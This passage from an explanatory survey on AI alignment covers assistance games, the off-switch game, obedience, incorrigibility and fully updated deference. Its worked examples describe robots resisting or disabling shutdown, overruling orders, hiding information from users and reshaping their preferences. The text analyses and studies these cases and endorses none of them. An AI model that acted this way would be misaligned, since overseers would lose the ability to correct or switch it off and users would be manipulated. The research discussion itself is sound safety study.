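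The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right λ. Aouad and colleagues could see where the gold reward peaked because they had the gold model, but no equivalent is available when a person's true preferences are unknown. Their formula suggests letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it doesn't give a starting value for K.

Staying close to the original behaviour also limits how well the system can do. A delivery robot that never exceeds 6 km/h gives the noodle-lover 2.46 when 2.61 was available. This loss hardly matters for a lunch delivery, but it would matter much more for a system meant to cure a disease, because no demonstration comes near to what that system has to do. The protection also depends on the original behaviour being safe and on small departures from it having small consequences. KL divergence doesn't measure those consequences.

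### Asking and revising along the way

A person can correct the proxy before the losses become large. In the recommendation website example, the proxy is good at first because revenue and engagement most need improving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a person keeps updating the proxy to cover the attributes she currently cares most about, each step is guaranteed to be an improvement until all the attributes are equally pressing. In the example, that happens when all four attributes reach 5.

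They assume that the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and doesn't interfere with her corrections. She also has to see the whole state of the world, including the attributes that the proxy leaves out. They show that she could even reach the best possible state if the robot also kept every attribute outside the current proxy constant, but they acknowledge that this is hard when the list of such attributes is long and unknown. The nearest practical equivalent for language models is to retrain the reward model on fresh feedback. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, this slows overoptimisation, though each round of retraining helps less than the last.

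The system can ask a question instead of waiting to be corrected. Taylor and colleagues describe a learner that keeps every hypothesis that fits its data reasonably well and asks about a case where those hypotheses give different answers. The delivery robot could ask whether 60 km/h is acceptable, and one answer would settle the question, which 40,000 lunches could barely help it answer. It needs to ask only about the speeds it is considering, so it would ask few questions as long as the hypotheses rarely differ on those speeds. A more capable system considers more plans that are unlike anything in its data, so it would have to ask more often or avoid those plans.

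As of 2016, most guarantees for this kind of learner assumed either that the set of hypotheses was very simple or that new cases would resemble old ones. Taylor and colleagues considered both assumptions far too strong for general use, partly because a system's actions change what it encounters. For example, spammers respond to a filter by rewriting their messages to get past it.

The system must also have a hypothesis that would prompt the question. Merker and colleagues' robot, for example, asks only about features that vary widely between demonstrations. Danger on the pavement hardly varied over the noodle-lover's walks because she can't walk very fast. Even with danger on its list of features, such a robot might take the lack of variation as a sign that she had been carefully controlling the danger, and so not ask.

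## Assistance games, in which the system stays uncertain about the goal

The delivery robot in the previous section could have learned by asking one question what it could barely infer from 40,000 lunches. But in most of the methods so far, the person acts as if nobody were watching, and the learner acts only after it has finished learning. In an assistance game, the machine learns while it acts. It shares an environment and a reward with a person, and the reward depends on what the person wants, which only she knows. Asking a question, giving a demonstration and switching the machine off are all moves in the game, and each is worth making if it raises the shared reward.

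### The cooperative game

The standard definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their game has states and a discount factor, like an MDP, but both players choose an action at each step. The next state depends on both actions, and so does the reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ represents the person's preferences. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees its value. After that, both see the state and each other's actions.

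In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns θ. If it instead adopted the reward function of people it watched drinking coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself.

Planning for two agents who see different things is usually very hard, because each has to consider everything the other might have seen. In this game θ is the only private fact, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both of them see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. The person applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from her action. The resulting problem is a partially observable MDP with a single planner. Its number of hidden states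 is the number of ordinary states times the number of possible θs. The robot therefore needs to track only the current state and its current probabilities for θ.

The reduction makes planning exponentially easier than in the general two-agent case, but planning is still hard. If the person has ten actions and there are 100 possible θs, the coordinator has 10¹⁰⁰ rules to choose from at every step.

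### Why the person should teach

Standard IRL assumes that the person does the task as well as she can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that doing the task this way is often a poor way to teach the robot, even if the robot expects her to do so. In their example, a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1.

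Suppose θ is 0.49. Acting for herself, she would make two staples, which are worth 1.02, instead of one of each, which are worth 1. The robot would conclude that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each and the robot infers that she values the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on what she makes herself but gains 4.1 on what the robot makes.

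She should make one of each when 1 + 50 is more than she would get from either 92 staples or 92 paperclips. This is true when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

They also ran simulations in which a person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then moved on its own. The person either collected as much reward as possible or chose a path that would teach the robot more. The robot used maximum entropy IRL in both cases. The table gives the robot's average regret over 500 random reward functions.

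| The person's behaviour | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as an expert | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Teaches | 0.2 | 4.3 |

The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, whereas the teacher also visited the second-best spot. With ten features, the robot's estimate of the reward function was still poor after teaching, but it was good enough to act on.

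The robot can gain more by taking into account that the person is teaching it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes earlier work showing that, in the best pair of strategies, the person chooses actions for what they convey and the robot interprets them accordingly. The paper itself looks for strategies that a robot can compute while it is operating. The two could achieve the best pair if they had agreed on their strategies beforehand, but real users haven't, and a robot that treats an ordinary action as teaching may learn the wrong thing.

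### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason.

Suppose a robot tidying the kitchen finds a box of old papers. It can throw the box away at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give the owner the chance to switch it off. Throwing the box away is worth 10 to her if the papers are rubbish and −10 if she wants them. Being off is worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's ignorance in such a case as a random draw by Nature, whose result only the person knows. If the robot thinks the papers are rubbish with probability p, then acting at once is worth

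10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring to her is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

| p | Acting at once | Deferring, she never errs | Deferring, she errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
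| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

If the human never errs, the robot does at least as well by deferring to her as by deciding for itself, because it then acts exactly when acting is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the robot believes, and that deferring is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

If she sometimes errs, deferring beats acting only when her error rate e is below 1 − p. When p is below a half, the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and deferring beats that only when e is below p. At p = 0.6 the robot defers to anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, but at p = 0.95 the limit is 5 per cent. A better-informed robot therefore has less reason to defer. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied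 toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. Under the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, the owner would choose wrongly 27 per cent of the time if the values were 1 and −1, but only about once in 22,000 times if they were 10 and −10. The robot would therefore decide small matters itself once p passed 73 per cent, and would ask about large ones unless it was almost certain. This works only if the owner can see how much is at stake.

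For a robot whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

advantage of deferring = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r is how strongly, on average, her decision responds to the action's value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the switch operated at random instead of being controlled by a person.

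A designer might try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, this reduced the value the robot produced, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates a person's utilities from the preferences she communicates. If she is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough. In the table, the robot is still uncertain at p = 0.95, but it won't defer to someone who errs 10 per cent of the time.

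### Orders and missing features

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to carry it out. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

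These results assume that the robot's model of her preferences includes everything she cares about. The delivery robot in the previous section had a penalty for each minute of travel but no term for danger. Suppose the noodle-lover orders it to go at 11 km/h, which is the best speed for her. In the robot's model, the fastest speed is best if the penalty is positive, and the slowest is best if it is negative. No penalty makes 11 km/h better than every other speed, so the robot treats her order as a slip and goes at 60 km/h. Even if she keeps repeating the order, the robot never considers that she might have another reason for it.

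In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than if they had obeyed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features, for a robot that picks whichever reward function makes the orders so far most probable. Such a robot should agree with the first order it receives, unless no reward function in its model makes that order best. The robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations, and checks whether it would have agreed with each one had it come first. If it would often have disagreed, features are probably missing, so it goes on obeying.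 This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well otherwise.

### Errors in the robot itself

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this test would miss. Suppose the robot's software treats washing a pan and throwing it away as the same action, "dealing with the pan", and the robot always performs that action by throwing the pan away. During the trial period, it correctly predicts that the owner will order it to deal with each pan, but once the trial is over, it throws them all away.

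Carey's main example is a sign error. A person's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One course of action is worth 2 − 52θ to her and another is worth 1, but in one robot in ten a programming mistake has turned the minus into a plus. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, and its prior is correct. But it calculates that the first course is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, and her orders only give it evidence about θ, so they can't change its decision. She loses 50 when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which happens in 5 per cent of cases. Over all cases, that is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the other cases together can add to the average.

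An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is better. It does help if the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe course and shut the robot down if it disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation where the switch works if it can achieve its aim another way.

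Rewarding the robot for shutting down can lead even a sound robot to shut down for no reason. The designers could instead set this reward equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover these robots because it requires the robot to have correct beliefs about what the person wants. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the program being right. He recommends a module small enough to verify, in a system with no incentive to remove or ignore it. He thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance framework but doesn't construct one.

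### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about the box. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide. Suppose the robot with p at 0.6 can read the owner's old letters and learn for certain whether she wants the papers. Disabling the switch, reading the letters and then acting is worth 6, while deferring to an owner who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 5.

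Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this a general obstacle, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A machine defers to people because they know things about its goal that it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can from them, it no longer has this reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off. The discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* also points out that uncertainty about the reward function matters only while there is more to learn about it.

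The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell. In the example, a machine thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips and a programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue. Letting people switch it off might then be better than guessing between the other two, but the machine does better still by staying on, finding out which one people want, and making as many of those as it can. If people want none of the three, the result is a disaster, even though the machine was trying to learn what they wanted.

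Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero, which they should never do. If optimising a slightly wrong final reward function gave people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up far from human values. Even a machine with a perfect learning rule wouldn't let anyone switch it off, although nobody would need to.

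If the machine's judgement is more accurate than people's, they lose nothing by letting it overrule them. Suppose the robot puts the probability that the papers are rubbish at 99 per cent, and the owner, who errs 10 per cent of the time, tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to 92 per cent, so the robot throws the papers away. If its probabilities are accurate, this is right in 11 cases out of 12.

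But suppose the robot considers only whether she needs the information in the papers, and it has already scanned every page. She wants to keep them because they are in her grandmother's handwriting. The robot does the same calculation, gets the same 92 per cent and throws them away. She can't tell from its confidence which of the two cases she is in.

The argument that people lose nothing therefore assumes that the machine's hypotheses include what people want, and that its model of their behaviour lets it learn this from the evidence. Russell is right that designers should avoid ruling out the truth, but the second assumption is harder to satisfy. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that a machine can't distinguish a person's preferences from her mistakes by her behaviour alone, so it could watch people indefinitely and settle on the wrong answer even if it never ruled out the right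 one. Uncertainty offers the most protection while the machine still has much to learn from people, and highly capable systems may pass that stage quickly.

### When the robot has private information

The off-switch game also assumes that the owner knows everything relevant about the action. In 2024 Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in the partially observable off-switch game. They found that a robot playing optimally will sometimes avoid being switched off even when the owner is perfectly rational.

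For example, suppose half of all boxes of papers are mouldy, and the robot can detect mould but the owner can't. Throwing out a mouldy box is worth 6 to her. Throwing out a mould-free one is worth −10 if she is attached to the papers and 2 if she isn't, and the robot thinks the two cases are equally likely.

If the robot always asks, an owner who is attached to her papers expects −2 from letting it go ahead, so she stops it and gets 0. An owner who isn't attached expects 4 and lets it continue, so the average is 2. The robot can raise the average to 3.5 by throwing out mouldy boxes without asking and asking only about sound ones. If it could tell her about the mould and she could trust what it said, it could ask every time without lowering the average.

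Garber and colleagues show that more communication never lowers the best achievable reward, but that limited communication can make the robot defer less. In the example, if the owner could tell the robot in advance whether she was attached to her papers, it would never need to ask.

Emmons and colleagues, also in 2024, showed that an assistant may have a reason to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose a robot will order someone's lunch every day from tomorrow, and thinks she is equally likely to be a café-lover or a noodle-lover. Today she chooses for herself, thinking only about today's lunch, and a queue at the noodle bar would lower the value of eating there by 3. If the robot shows her the queue, she goes to the café whichever type she is, and it learns nothing. If it hides the queue, she goes to the place she likes best, and it learns her taste. A noodle-lover is then worse off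 by 2 than at the café, an average loss of 1 over the two types. But knowing her taste is worth an average of 0.5 at every later lunch, so hiding the queue leaves her better off overall if the robot will order more than two lunches.

The robot no longer has this reason to interfere if she can tell it what she likes, or if she considers how her choice of lunch today will affect it. But Emmons and colleagues also prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere even when the person plays optimally. The robot in this example hides the queue for the noodle-lover's benefit, unlike a system that has learned through RLHF to hide its failures, but she may still object.

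### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for small problems, typically with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person follows a blueprint to build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and her assistant helps without seeing the blueprint. Every block that either of them correctly places or removes adds 1 to the score, and every mistake subtracts 1.

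An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even after adjustments, it built only 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. The resulting assistant built 27 per cent of the house.

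The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared several models of them. Simulated builders that aimed only for reward, including one close to Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast. The near-Boltzmann builder finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 per cent. Models that copied people's actions predicted them well but fell behind as small errors accumulated. The most useful model combined copying with planning and built at about the same speed as people.

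Laidlaw and colleagues then used that simulated builder to compare the new assistant with two others. The first predicted what a person would do next and acted when it was confident, as code-completion tools do. The second also learned to imitate a skilled human assistant, as in supervised fine-tuning.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
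| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house once for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of blocks participants had to place or break themselves. It learned from corrections, such as when it built a wall too high and removed the remaining extra blocks after the person broke one.

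This is good evidence that a machine can plan usefully while unsure which of an enormous number of goals is the right one. It is weaker evidence about the disputes over deference, because the true goal was always a house, the assistant knew exactly how a blueprint determined the reward, and the experiments didn't test whether it would let anyone switch it off. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply in this setting because people can't easily judge a single action, such as a step to the left. They warn against one of the adjustments they tried with PPO, which rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

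They suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to deceive the user, since fooling the user wouldn't fool the judge. The judge would still need a correct description of the task, which is easier to supply for a program with hidden tests than for personal advice.

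Two papers from July 2026 address how to compute solutions to assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives exact solutions for games in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient algorithms for repeated interactions, whose average reward approaches at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of policies would have achieved. It also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The algorithms specify the person's behaviour as well as the assistant's, so the guarantee may not hold for people who behave differently.

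### Preferences that the assistant can change

In cooperative IRL, θ never changes, but a real assistant can influence what people want. Suppose a robot can bring the noodle-lover either noodles, which she values at 1, or instant soup, which she now values at 0. After ten days of soup, she would value soup at 2 and still value noodles at 1. The table shows the value of 100 lunches by three standards.

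| What the robot brings | Her tastes at the time | Her original tastes | Her later tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles every day | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Soup every day | 180 | 0 | 200 |

If the robot counts the reward she gets at the time, it will change her tastes whenever the new ones are easier to satisfy. Using her original tastes prevents this but would also stop the robot from helping her learn to enjoy something she would be glad to have discovered. Her later tastes favour soup, but the robot caused those tastes.

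In 2024 Carroll and colleagues extended the MDP to include preferences that change over time and can be influenced by the system. They showed that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing people in ways they may not want. They also compared eight definitions of what it means for a system to serve someone whose preferences can change. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or made the system too cautious. For instance, a robot that avoided all influence could hardly recommend a restaurant to someone, since eating there might change that person's tastes.
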